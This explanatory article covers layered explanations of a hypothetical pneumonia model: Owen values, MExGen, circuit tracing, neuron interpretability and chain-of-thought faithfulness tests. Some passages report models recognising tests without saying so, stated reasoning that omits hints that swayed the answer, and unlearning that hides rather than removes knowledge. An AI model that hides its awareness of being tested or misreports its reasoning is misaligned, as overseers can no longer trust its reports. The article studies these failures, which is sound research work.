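The ordinary Shapley values give the symptoms more credit because the extra 8 points go to the input that completes the combination of a symptom and an imaging finding. In a random order of the ten inputs, one of the eight imaging inputs comes first 80% of the time, and a symptom then completes the combination, so the symptoms get 6.4 of the 8 points. Owen values give each group 4 points, however long the report is.

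The values at the two levels also don't match. If each of the two groups counts as a single input, the Shapley value of imaging is 44, but the ordinary Shapley values of its eight members add up to only 41.6. *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition* (Zheng, Deng and Zhang) calls this mismatch an attribution conflict. An explanation that combined the two calculations would give the doctor details that don't add up to the overview. Owen values avoid this because a group always gets the credit it would have had as one unit, as SHAP's documentation explains.

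The last row of the table gives the best reason to show groups first. With either method, each imaging input now scores lower than the cough. A ranked list of single inputs would put fever and cough at the top, even though imaging contributed about twice as much as the symptoms in total. Miroshnikov and colleagues describe this as a general problem with inputs that carry the same information. Each gets only part of the credit, so these inputs rank lower and less useful ones rank higher.

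Grouping also saves computing time. Calculating exact ordinary Shapley values for 30 inputs involves about a billion combinations. If the inputs are split into five groups of six, Miroshnikov and colleagues' complexity formula gives about 2,000 combinations for the members of one group. The method extends to groups within groups, so an explanation can have more than two levels. SHAP's software calculates Owen values this way, and the work grows with the square of the number of inputs if the hierarchy is evenly divided.

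### Deciding which inputs belong together

Owen values depend on how someone chooses to group the inputs. In the four-input example, suppose the developer groups them by document instead, so that the symptom list, the X-ray and the radiology report are each a group. The same calculation then gives each group 21.3 points.

The overview would then show the doctor that the three documents contributed equally. With the original groups, it shows that imaging contributed more than twice as much as the symptoms. Both overviews are correct for the same model and patient, but the one grouped by document is more likely to mislead him because it presents the X-ray and a description of it as separate evidence.

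Choosing groups is harder for images because nobody has labelled the parts. Zhou and colleagues criticise two common methods. A regular grid can cut an object into pieces, and grouping neighbouring pixels by colour can merge unrelated things. In a chest X-ray, either method might put half of an opacity in the same group as a rib. Their method starts from the image's edges and builds groups that stay consistent from one level to the next. They report more accurate attributions than the alternatives on image and tabular data, but a group that is useful for calculation may not be one a radiologist would recognise.

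With tabular data, people can define the groups themselves. SHAP's *Simple California Demo 2.0* does this for housing data. One of its hierarchies puts latitude and longitude under "Location", then combines "Location" with facts about the neighbours under "Area".

Miroshnikov and colleagues group inputs by how strongly they are statistically dependent, which prevents related inputs from splitting the credit across groups. These groups can conflict with the categories doctors use. Fever and a high white blood cell count often occur together, but a doctor would look for the fever among the symptoms and the cell count among the blood tests. It seems best to use the doctor's categories for the overview and add a note when inputs in different categories carry much the same information.

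Members with opposite signs can cancel out here too, so the overview should show a group containing +20 and −20 as two opposing entries.

### Splitting a long text step by step

The invented model outputs a percentage, but many language models answer in sentences. Their inputs may also be too long to score every word. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, developed a method called MExGen for models that summarise a text or answer questions about it. It works in four steps:

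1. Divide the input into large units, such as sentences.
2. Run the model on versions of the input with some units removed, and convert each result into a number. This can be the similarity between the new answer and the original one or, if the model reveals its probabilities, the probability of the original answer.
3. Calculate an attribution for each unit from these numbers, using a method similar to LIME or SHAP, or simply by removing one unit at a time.
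4. Split the most important units into phrases or words, leave the others whole, and repeat the calculation.

To decide which units to split, MExGen first rescales the attributions so that the lowest becomes −1 and the highest becomes 1:

ψₛ = 2 (ξₛ − min ξ) / (max ξ − min ξ) − 1,

where ξₛ is the attribution of unit s. It then splits a unit if it is among the k highest and its rescaled score reaches a chosen threshold.

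Suppose the five sentences of a radiology report have attributions of 0.50, 0.32, 0.10, 0.05 and −0.10, which are rescaled to 1, 0.40, −0.33, −0.50 and −1. With k = 3 and a threshold of 1/3, which the researchers used for one small summarisation model, MExGen splits the first two sentences. It doesn't split the third, which is among the top three but scores below the threshold. For larger models, the researchers split the top quarter of the sentences without a threshold. For short question-answering passages, they split only the top sentence.

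Splitting only the important sentences saves a lot of computation, but it can miss evidence that appears twice. For the larger models, the researchers found the important sentences by removing one at a time. If two sentences mention the same infiltrate, removing either one leaves the other in place, so both may get low scores and not be split.

The main test removed the highest-ranked parts of the input, up to 20% of the text, and measured how much the output changed. A larger change means the method was better at finding the parts that mattered. MExGen's LIME-like version beat SHAP's hierarchical method on seven of the eight combinations of model and dataset. The largest difference was for Llama-3 answering questions about short passages, where MExGen scored 56.4 and SHAP's method 38.5. The exception was Flan-UL2 summarising longer news articles, where the scores were 32.1 and 33.2.

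Monteiro Paes and colleagues also asked two language models to rank the parts of an article by their importance for the summary they had just written. MExGen's rankings scored higher in every comparison. For DeepSeek-V3, the larger model, MExGen scored 12.7 against the model's 10.5 on one news dataset and 14.1 against 13.5 on the other. The second difference is small, and today's much stronger models might rank their inputs better. An advantage of MExGen is that its rankings are based on the model's behaviour rather than the model's own account of it. A hospital could also produce them without the developer's help, since the method can work with only the model's text output.

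It is less clear whether readers want the finer units. The 2024 version of *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* reports a survey of 88 people who work with machine learning. They showed no significant preference between attributions for whole sentences and attributions for a mixture of sentences and smaller units. The participants read news summaries and had no decision to make, so doctors checking a diagnosis might answer differently.

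### The pneumonia explanation in three layers

The four-input example now has everything needed for the doctor's explanation. Assume that the doctor has already recorded a provisional diagnosis. The overview could read:

> The model estimates a 74% probability of pneumonia. Without this patient's findings, its estimate would be 10%. Imaging raised the estimate by 44 percentage points and symptoms raised it by 20. The two imaging findings probably describe the same abnormality, so they are not independent evidence. The model did not use blood tests or the patient's medical history. Among past patients here with estimates between 70% and 80%, about 7 in 10 had pneumonia.

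If he opens the two groups, he gets a breakdown:

> The imaging findings raised the estimate by 44 points: 22 from the opacity on the X-ray and 22 from "new infiltrate" in the radiology report. Either finding alone would have raised the estimate as much as both together. The symptoms raised it by 20 points: 12 from fever and 8 from cough. These figures include 8 points that the model adds when a patient has both a symptom and an imaging finding.

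Opening a single finding takes him to its source:

> The X-ray shows a 2 cm opacity in the right lower lobe, and you can view the original image with or without the outline. The phrase "new infiltrate" comes from the radiology report, where you can view the full sentence, the radiologist's name and the time of writing. A nurse measured a fever of 38.9 °C at 07:40, and the patient reported having a cough for three days. The hospital's reference text, not the model, lists partial collapse of the lung, bleeding and a tumour as other possible causes of a similar opacity.

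The measurements and the record of past patients are invented, and a hospital would have to supply its own. The doctor can use the sources to check both the model and the patient's record. If the nurse wrote 36.9 °C in the note, he has found an error in the input that no attribution would reveal. The list of other causes follows Wallis and Shortliffe's treatment of signs. It needs its own label because it comes from medical knowledge, and the model may never have evaluated those alternatives.

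### What belongs in the overview

A useful test for the overview is whether the doctor could make a worse decision from reading only the overview. The example therefore mentions the overlap between the imaging findings there, even though it looks like a technical detail, because a doctor who didn't know about it might think that two separate findings supported the diagnosis.

A finding may belong in the overview even if its attribution is small. Suppose the model often gives false alarms when patients lie down for the X-ray, and this patient was lying down. Her position might have a tiny attribution or none at all, but the doctor needs to know about it. Using Wallis and Shortliffe's importance score, the writer can select findings by their attributions and then add anything that clinicians have marked as important.

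Alu and Oluwadare (2026), in *An auditable and source-verified framework for clinical AI decision support*, propose a different kind of layered explanation. A language model answers a doctor's question using a curated collection of guidelines and studies. The doctor first sees a short recommendation with a few of the strongest citations, and can then open the detailed reasons, further sources and a log of how the system reached its answer.

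Their example is a patient with suspected sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and low blood pressure. The system recommends an immediate infusion of 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram of body weight and cites an international guideline. Next to the citation, it states that the guideline's recommendation is strong but based on evidence rated as low quality. The evidence rating belongs in the overview because a busy doctor might otherwise assume that a strong recommendation rests on strong evidence.

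Alu and Oluwadare haven't built the system, so the example shows only what they intend. The sources also differ from the attributions in the pneumonia explanation, because a guideline can support a recommendation without being the reason the language model gave it. To try to close this gap, their design restricts the model to the retrieved sources and has a second program check that those sources support the answer. But Alu and Oluwadare acknowledge that systems of this type sometimes attach the wrong citation.

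General design advice doesn't settle what each layer should contain. *Overview of basic design recommendations for user-centered explanation interfaces* (Jung, Schuler and colleagues, 2025) condenses 240 recommendations from 47 articles into 64. These include advice to consider how much detail to show and whether to offer more on demand, but none specifies the right amount. About 69% of the 64 rest on three articles or fewer. Jung and colleagues conclude that the evidence can't support strict guidelines for particular kinds of clinical systems.

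### When nobody opens the details

Offering layers of explanation on request is of little use if doctors never request them. MYCIN, an earlier expert system that advised doctors on antibiotics, had a WHY command that normally explained one rule at a time. To get a summary of several rules, users had to type a number after the command to set the level of detail. Wallis and Shortliffe report, without giving usage figures, that people seldom used this feature, and they blame the need to specify a number.

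Users of a coarse-to-fine explanation have to request the evidence, whereas MYCIN's users had to request the summary. In either case, people who keep to what the program shows by default could miss the part they have to request. MYCIN's users also had to guess which number would produce a useful answer. A button labelled "Show the two imaging findings" is easier for a doctor to use because he knows what he will get.

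Jung and colleagues warn that people may have little time for explanations and may spend less time on them as they get used to a system. A doctor might open every layer of an explanation in the first week and none in the third month. By then he may trust the model more, and he would be less likely to notice an error in the sources.

Wallis and Shortliffe would have preferred MYCIN to recognise by itself when a summary was appropriate. A modern system could likewise open the relevant details automatically, for instance when the model's diagnosis differs from the doctor's provisional one or when a single finding accounts for most of the estimate. It should do this rarely, since a doctor who has to close the same panel for every patient will soon stop reading it.

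The hospital can also record which layers doctors open, and for which patients, to find the parts of the explanation they never see. If almost nobody opens the imaging group, a note about a blurred X-ray has to move to the overview. These records can't show whether the layers help doctors make better decisions, which requires a test with readers.

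## Giving a fine-grained explanation of the model's internals

The doctor's explanation covers only the X-ray and the patient's record. A developer may have to look inside the pneumonia model to find out why it gave a healthy person the same diagnosis last week.

### Features and circuits

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each one. Attention layers copy information between these lists. They alternate with multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which contain the neurons and process each list separately.

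A feature is a direction in the space of these numbers that represents something, such as a lung infection. To measure how active a feature is, a researcher multiplies each number in the token's list by the matching number in the direction and adds up the products. Suppose the list has only two numbers and the direction is (0.6, 0.8). A token with the numbers (3, 4) scores 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, so the feature is active. A token with (4, −3) scores 0, although its numbers have the same magnitudes. The researcher therefore has to look at the numbers together to tell whether the feature is active.

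Nobody knows the useful directions in advance, so researchers train a second network to find them. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a type called a transcoder, which learns to reproduce the output of the model's MLPs from a large stock of features. Training minimises

Σ ‖ŷ − y‖² + λ · S,

where y is the real output of an MLP, ŷ is the transcoder's copy, and S is a penalty that grows as more features become active. A larger λ produces a simpler but less accurate copy. Researchers then read the passages that activate a feature most strongly and give it a label, so "lung infection" is their interpretation of the feature.

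A circuit is a set of connected parts that perform a task together.

### How two attention heads continue a name

One of the simplest known circuits completes repeated patterns. Suppose a radiology report begins "Maria Lopez has a cough" and ends "The doctor will call Maria". The model predicts "Lopez" as the next word. (We can assume that each word is one token.)

The circuit consists of two attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer. From each token's numbers, a head computes a query, a key and a value. It compares a token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, and copies most from the tokens whose keys match best:

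output = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V.

Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a key. Softmax turns the matches into weights that add up to 1.

The name is completed in three steps:

1. At "Lopez", a previous-token head in an early layer copies information from the word before it. The numbers for "Lopez" now also record that "Maria" came first.
2. At the second "Maria", an induction head in a later layer computes a query that matches any token preceded by "Maria". The key for "Lopez" fits.
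3. The induction head copies "Lopez" to the second "Maria", which makes "Lopez" the likely next word.

The circuit needs both heads. It works for names that never appeared in the training data, because it relies on repetition within the text. According to Atakishiyev and colleagues, researchers have suggested that induction heads may account for most of large models' ability to pick up patterns from a prompt.

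### Copying an internal state from one run into another

This account of the circuit could be wrong, but the developer can test it with activation patching. The developer runs the model on the original report and saves its internal states, then prepares an altered report that begins "Elena Lopez". In the altered report, the previous-token head records "Elena" at "Lopez", so the induction head finds no match for "Maria".

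The developer then runs the altered report again but replaces the previous-token head's output at "Lopez" with the saved one. Everything after that point computes as usual. If the account is right, "Lopez" should become likely again even though the report still says "Elena". The share of the effect that returns is

recovery = (p_patched − p_altered) / (p_original − p_altered),

where each p is the probability of "Lopez" in that run. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

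| Run | Probability of "Lopez" | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Original report | 90% | |
| Altered report | 10% | |
| Altered report, previous-token head patched | 74% | 80% |
| Altered report, unrelated head patched | 12% | 2.5% |

Atakishiyev and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zhang and Nanda in which different measures and patching methods led to different interpretations. They also cite work on GPT-2 in which some attention heads took over when others stopped working, so switching off an important part may have little effect.

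They also cite a study that matters to anyone who wants to repair a model. Hase and colleagues used a form of patching to locate facts in a language model, and found that where a fact was located had almost no bearing on where editing it would succeed.

### Tracing one answer with an attribution graph

To use patching, a developer needs some idea of which part to test. An attribution graph can suggest candidates by tracing one output back through the features that contributed to it. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from Anthropic:

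1. They trained a transcoder with 30 million features to stand in for the model's MLPs.
2. For each prompt, they kept the attention patterns from the model's own run and added error nodes, which are corrections for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce.
3. They calculated how much each active feature contributed to later ones. The contribution of feature s to feature t is its activation times the strength of their connection for that prompt, or aₛ · wₛₜ.
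4. They removed the features and connections that contributed little to the output.
5. They sorted related features into groups by hand and labelled the groups.
6. They suppressed or swapped groups in the original model to see whether its output changed as the graph predicted.

Ameisen and colleagues report that pruning typically removes nine in ten nodes and about 20% of the behaviour that the graph explains. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections often remain, so researchers have to group the nodes by hand.

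In one example, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph led from "Dallas" features to "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to produce "Austin". A direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin" also contributed. When the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This experiment works much like activation patching, except that it transfers features.

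In one medical example, the prompt described a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant, with abdominal pain, a headache, nausea, high blood pressure and mildly raised liver enzymes. Asked which other symptom to check, the model answered "visual disturbances". The prompt did not mention preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, but features for it were active. The pregnancy contributed most to their activation, followed by the blood pressure. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders were also active. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model suggested asking about decreased appetite, which is common in those disorders.

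### A fine-grained explanation can be local

The preeclampsia graph is mechanistic and local, although Atakishiyev and colleagues treat mechanistic explanations as accounts of the entire model. The graph's attention patterns and error nodes apply to only one prompt. The induction circuit covers many prompts but only one task.

The table sets these two beside explanations that relate inputs to outputs:

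| | Relates inputs to outputs | Describes the internals |
|---|---|---|
| One output | SHAP attributions for one patient | attribution graph for one answer |
| Many outputs | ranking of the most influential inputs | induction circuit |

Ameisen and colleagues also examined connections between features that hold across all prompts. These were often harder to interpret than the graph for a single prompt, because they include connections that don't contribute to a particular answer. A developer may therefore find it easier to start with a local explanation.

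For last week's false alarm, the developer might receive this:

> In its answer for a healthy patient, the model gave the word "pneumonia" a probability of 71%. The strongest path to this word ran from features for "X-ray taken lying down" through features for "seriously ill patient" to features for "pneumonia". Features for "lung opacity" were inactive. When we suppressed the "lying down" features in the original model, the probability fell to 24%. Suppressing an equally active but unrelated group of features only lowered it to 69%. The graph does not explain why attention heads moved this information from the image to the answer, and error nodes supplied 30% of the input to the "pneumonia" features. We have tested this path for only one patient.

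These findings are invented. The paragraph about suppression is essential because the graph describes the transcoder version of the model, which may work differently from the original. The developer should next repeat the test on other false alarms and on patients who had pneumonia, since a repair could make the model miss real cases.

Once the developer suspects the patient's position, they could test the idea without looking inside the model, by comparing false alarms among patients who were standing and patients who were lying down. Lindsey and colleagues make a similar point about simpler tools. They expect that finding the right hypothesis will often be harder than testing it, and they see finding hypotheses as the main use of the graphs.

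### Neurons or learned features

Researchers began training transcoders and similar networks because single neurons seemed impossible to interpret. Many respond to several apparently unrelated things. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it has to spread each concept over many of them.

Early results supported this view. In a 2023 Anthropic study of a small language model, researchers split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. A rater who didn't know which were neurons and which were features gave the median neuron 0 out of 14 for interpretability and scored the features much higher. An OpenAI project from the same year found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

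*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that better tools and newer models have made individual neurons easier to interpret. Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units. In preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of these units had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. Some neurons seem to respond to a random mixture of things, but their training history shows how those things are connected. One responded to "iy" early in training, then to "diy", and later to "do it yourself". Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis and notes that the percentages depend on how one treats weak activations and what counts as one job.

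*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study from the same company, Goodfire, reports more detailed measurements for another model. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the activations studied to zero raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote a description of each neuron, and a language model could use these descriptions to tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

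This test is easy because it uses random text for comparison. The description "Colorado" will separate a passage about Denver from a recipe, but may not separate it from a passage about Utah. In a harder test, the researchers removed a neuron and replaced its activations with ones predicted from its description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage. They acknowledge that some neurons mix unrelated concepts.

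Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in a Llama model responds to two unrelated topics, a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, so one readable neuron seldom explains an answer by itself.

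The number of neurons can still make an explanation unmanageable. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply to the Goodfire work, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in prediction error within the same 2.9%. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

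Ameisen and colleagues report only around a hundred active features per token, but comparing this figure with the Gemma neuron count favours features too much. Their largest transcoder for a small research model reproduced that model's most likely next word for just half of the test prompts, whereas the neurons in the Gemma count preserve nearly all of the model's accuracy. A particular answer may also depend on far fewer neurons than the model needs for predictions in general. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons are as sparse a basis as features from sparse autoencoders, which are closely related to transcoders, and traced circuits directly through neurons.

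Neurons now seem the better place to start when debugging. They are part of the model, so the developer doesn't have to train a second network or allow for its errors. Learned features are still useful when an answer depends on thousands of small contributions that make sense only in combination.

### Turning internal states into prose

A large model has too many units for people to label by hand. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* describes a system in which language models write the labels, and several ways to score the labels.

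More recent tools describe a whole activation in sentences instead of listing its features. *LatentQA* trains a second language model to answer a user's open-ended questions about a model's activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduces natural language autoencoders, which consist of two copies of the model under study. One copy turns an activation into text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original.

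The researchers use this indirect measure because nobody knows what an activation encodes, as Anthropic explains in its introduction to the method. The descriptions became more informative during training, but training doesn't directly reward them for being faithful or easy to understand. A description could contain enough true information for the second copy to rebuild the activation and still include a false sentence that the copy ignores.

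Prose makes internal states accessible to people who can't read an attribution graph, such as auditors, but it also makes errors harder to notice. Suppose the tool describes an activation in the pneumonia model as "patient with fever and a lung infection". The language model writing the description could have added the fever only because fever often accompanies an infection. Even if the activation does encode a fever, the diagnosis may not depend on it. The developer can test this by suppressing the fever information in the model and checking whether the diagnosis changes.

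### Finding faults and examining models before release

Researchers at AI companies are the main readers of fine-grained explanations, which they use to debug models and audit them before release. Clinicians have shown little interest in a model's inner workings.

In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural language autoencoders to examine the model's internals. They found signs that the model recognised some situations as tests without saying so in its text, and they supported the finding with independent methods. This matters because a model that recognises a test may behave differently after release.

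Examining a model's internals can also show that a fix didn't work. Developers sometimes train a model to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge, for example about cyberattacks, and then check whether it does worse on questions about the subject. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, which a low score on the questions would not have revealed.

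In one debugging example, Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, and it named a famous paper by other people. Features that make the model decline to answer are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. Karpathy's name was familiar enough to suppress them even though the model lacked the information to name one of his papers. When the researchers suppressed the familiarity features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. In related experiments, however, they often had to push features far beyond their normal range, which suggests that they had found only part of the mechanism.

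In other cases the method gave no clear answer. One prompt described a man with fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, and the model suggested asking about chest pain. That question can help distinguish heart failure from a sudden blockage of blood flow to the heart, but the researchers couldn't tell from the graph whether the model had compared the two conditions.

Simpler tools sometimes work better. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

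A convincing explanation may also reflect the method rather than the model. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, point out that attributions, sparse autoencoders and even causal tests can give plausible results for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a brain-scanning experiment in which standard statistics appeared to show a dead salmon responding to human emotions. A developer can run the same analysis on an untrained copy of the pneumonia model and distrust any pattern that appears in both models.

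An audit that finds no problems is weak evidence of safety. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method would quite probably miss the computation that mattered.

Two leading research teams have since moved away from trying to explain whole models. Google DeepMind's team announced a change to more practical goals in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic, where the team now focuses on monitoring models and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. One reason is that newer models can solve harder problems without writing down their reasoning, so reading their text is less likely to reveal a fault.

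### Cost and coverage

Training a transcoder takes a lot of resources up front, but a developer can then use it for any number of prompts. Reading the graphs also takes practice. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. When the method worked, the overall picture was usually clear within one or two hours, though experiments to confirm it could take longer. If failed attempts take as long as successful ones, each useful explanation takes about four to eight hours.

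Each graph also covers only one token. A written diagnosis may contain hundreds, so the developer has to choose the few that state the decision, such as "pneumonia". Even for those tokens, the graphs don't show why the attention heads moved information where they did, which may be what went wrong.

Claude 3.5 Haiku was already a small model when Anthropic released it in October 2024, but other methods work on larger ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' autoencoders work on Claude Opus 4.6, and Cammarata reports similar results for neurons in models with trillions of parameters. These methods describe what individual states or neurons represent, but they don't fully explain how the model reached an answer.

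All of them need access to the model's activations. A hospital that uses a model through a company's online service doesn't have this access, so its developers would have to ask the company to investigate the false alarm or use a model whose weights are public.

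## Checking that every level is true to the model

An explanation with several levels can fail because the levels contradict each other, or because they agree with each other but not with the model. If the pneumonia overview gives fever as the main reason, while the details attribute most of the diagnosis to the X-ray, the doctor can see that one of them must be wrong. But if both levels give the X-ray as the main reason, and the model actually based its diagnosis on the words "suspected pneumonia" on the request form, he has no way to notice the error.

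*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes both failures in the reasoning that language models write out before an answer. In one illustration, the written reasoning gives the longest side of a triangle as 16 cm but then adds up the sides using the correct length, 13 cm, an inconsistency that a careful reader can catch. In the other, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 and, when asked how, described the method taught in schools, adding the digits and carrying the one. Internally, it had relied partly on something more like a lookup table, with features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. The description was coherent and the sum was right, so only examining the internals could reveal the mismatch.

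### Why the evidence may just support the overview

A language model generates each word to fit the text before it. If the doctor asks for an overview and then for the evidence, the model generates evidence that fits the overview. It is likely to include details that support the overview, whether or not they influenced the diagnosis. The two levels can therefore agree even if neither shows how the model reached the diagnosis.

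The doctor could ask for each level in a separate conversation. This would make contradictions easier to find, but agreement would still prove little, because the model could use the same general knowledge about pneumonia each time.

Asking a model the same question repeatedly can at least show how unstable its stated reasons are. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) asked six language models 150 medical exam questions, ten times each. On average, 73% to 96% of a model's answers to a question were the same, depending on the model, but its lists of key factors from any two runs shared only about 3% to 14% of their entries. The true overlap may be higher if the comparison treated different wordings of the same factor as different factors.

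Building all the levels from one set of measurements, as in the doctor's three-layer explanation, is safer. The levels then agree because they describe the same results, and the hospital can check those results against the model.

### How often stated reasons omit an influence

Researchers often test a model's stated reasoning by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), for example, uses the sentence "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is" followed by an option other than the one the model chose without the hint. If the model switches to that option, the hint presumably influenced it, and the researchers check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

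In a 2025 experiment of this kind by Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 reasoning models with public weights and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. The figures depend on who or what judges the text. Three automatic methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

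Using a keyword search, Young also found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' intermediate reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. A short explanation can therefore omit an influence that the longer text mentions, and most people read only the final answer.

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, added hints to 100 medical exam questions. When the hint named a wrong option, accuracy fell sharply:

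| Model | Accuracy without a hint | Accuracy with a misleading hint | Explanations that mention the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 92% | 27% | almost none |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 86% | 17% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 15% | almost none |

Newer models have since replaced all three, and weaknesses can disappear between generations. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues misled GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by always putting the correct answer to the example questions in the same position. Afolabi and colleagues tried a similar trick and found almost no effect. A hospital therefore has to test the model it uses.

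*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, so these tests may overstate the problem. An explanation always leaves something out, and the steps it includes may still have affected the answer. But some omissions matter a lot to the reader. If the pneumonia model followed the suspicion on the request form, the doctor needs to know that its diagnosis is not a second opinion.

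### Three medical explanations and what each guarantees

Atakishiyev and colleagues use three of their medical examples to argue that faithfulness depends on how explicitly a method controls the model's decision-making.

In the first, ChatGPT justified its diagnosis of Crohn's disease with the loss of folds and slight thickening in the last part of the small intestine, along with a second, similar area. A doctor can confirm that both findings are in the radiology report, but nothing guarantees that they led to the diagnosis. The prompt may also have influenced it, since it told ChatGPT to act as a specialist in inflammatory bowel disease and asked whether the patient had Crohn's. ChatGPT's justification mentions neither. Someone could test either influence by asking an open question about the same report or by deleting the two findings from it.

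In the second case, a classifier labeled a chest X-ray report as normal. The report had sentences such as "There is no pleural effusion or pneumothorax", and LIME gave the word "no" the highest attribution. LIME's explanation comes with a stronger guarantee than the chatbot's because its numbers come from running the classifier, but the equation LIME fits to those runs may fit them poorly.

The word "no" may well be a faithful reason, even though it looks like a poor one. The classifier could have learned that reports full of "no" usually describe healthy patients. The attribution doesn't show whether the classifier also uses the words that follow "no", but testing it on a report that reads "no improvement in the large opacity" would help to find out.

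In the third, called rationale extraction, a selector reads the whole report and picks out words for the classifier. The design guarantees that the classifier sees only those words, but the selector's reasons for choosing them remain hidden. Atakishiyev and colleagues therefore go too far when they say it guarantees that the selected words are truly the reason for the decision.

*The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (2021) gives an extreme example. A selector could make the prediction itself, then pass the classifier only the first word of the text if the answer is positive and the first two words if it is negative. The classifier would only have to count the words. The highlighted words would be exactly what the classifier received, but their meaning would have played no part in the decision.

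Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, looked for signs of this in real systems. They trained another network to guess a system's decisions from only the positions of the selected words. Its accuracy ranged from barely above chance to 69% on film reviews, where random guessing would give 50%. This shows that the positions carry information about the decision, but not that the classifier uses it. The information could come from the reviews themselves, for instance if favourable and unfavourable reviewers tend to put their verdicts in different places.

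Jacovi and Goldberg also describe a selector that bases its decision on one passage but passes a different one to the classifier. In the pneumonia case, the selector might rely on a note that the patient was lying down, then pass on only "new infiltrate". The doctor would see a sensible medical reason and not learn that the selector had relied on the note.

They propose reversing the order. The classifier first decides from the full text, then the selector looks for words that support the decision, and a final step checks that the classifier reaches the same decision from those words alone. This shows that the words are enough for the diagnosis, though other words might have been enough too.

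### What the attention map leaves open

In the survey's own pneumonia example, the detailed evidence is an attention map that highlights the opacity and the phrase "new infiltrate". The map shows nothing about fever or cough, so readers can't use it to confirm the overview's claim that these symptoms contributed.

The attention map is also weak evidence about the two imaging findings. An attention head multiplies each weight by a value, and the map shows only the weights. A heavily weighted patch of the X-ray contributes almost nothing if its values are close to zero. In later layers, a patch's values may also include information from elsewhere in the image, so the highlighting on the opacity could partly reflect something else, such as the patient's position.

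*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar point about probes, small models trained to read information from a network's internal states. A probe may find the opacity in those states even if the network never uses it. Testing whether the diagnosis depends on the opacity requires changing the opacity and running the model again.

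### Deleting findings from the four-input example

The invented model behind the doctor's explanation is simple enough to test completely. It estimates a 74% probability of pneumonia from fever, cough, the opacity and the phrase "new infiltrate". The table compares the attributions calculated earlier with the effect of deleting each finding.

| Deleted | New estimate | Fall in percentage points | Attribution |
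|---|---|---|---|
| Fever | 64% | 10 | 12 |
| Cough | 68% | 6 | 8 |
| Opacity | 74% | 0 | 22 |
| Phrase | 74% | 0 | 22 |
| Fever and cough | 50% | 24 | 20 |
| Opacity and phrase | 26% | 48 | 44 |

Deleting the opacity doesn't change the estimate, although its attribution is 22, because the phrase carries the same information. Deleting both lowers the estimate from 74% to 26%. The attributions are calculated correctly, but they divide the credit among the findings, while the deletion test measures the effect of removing one of them.

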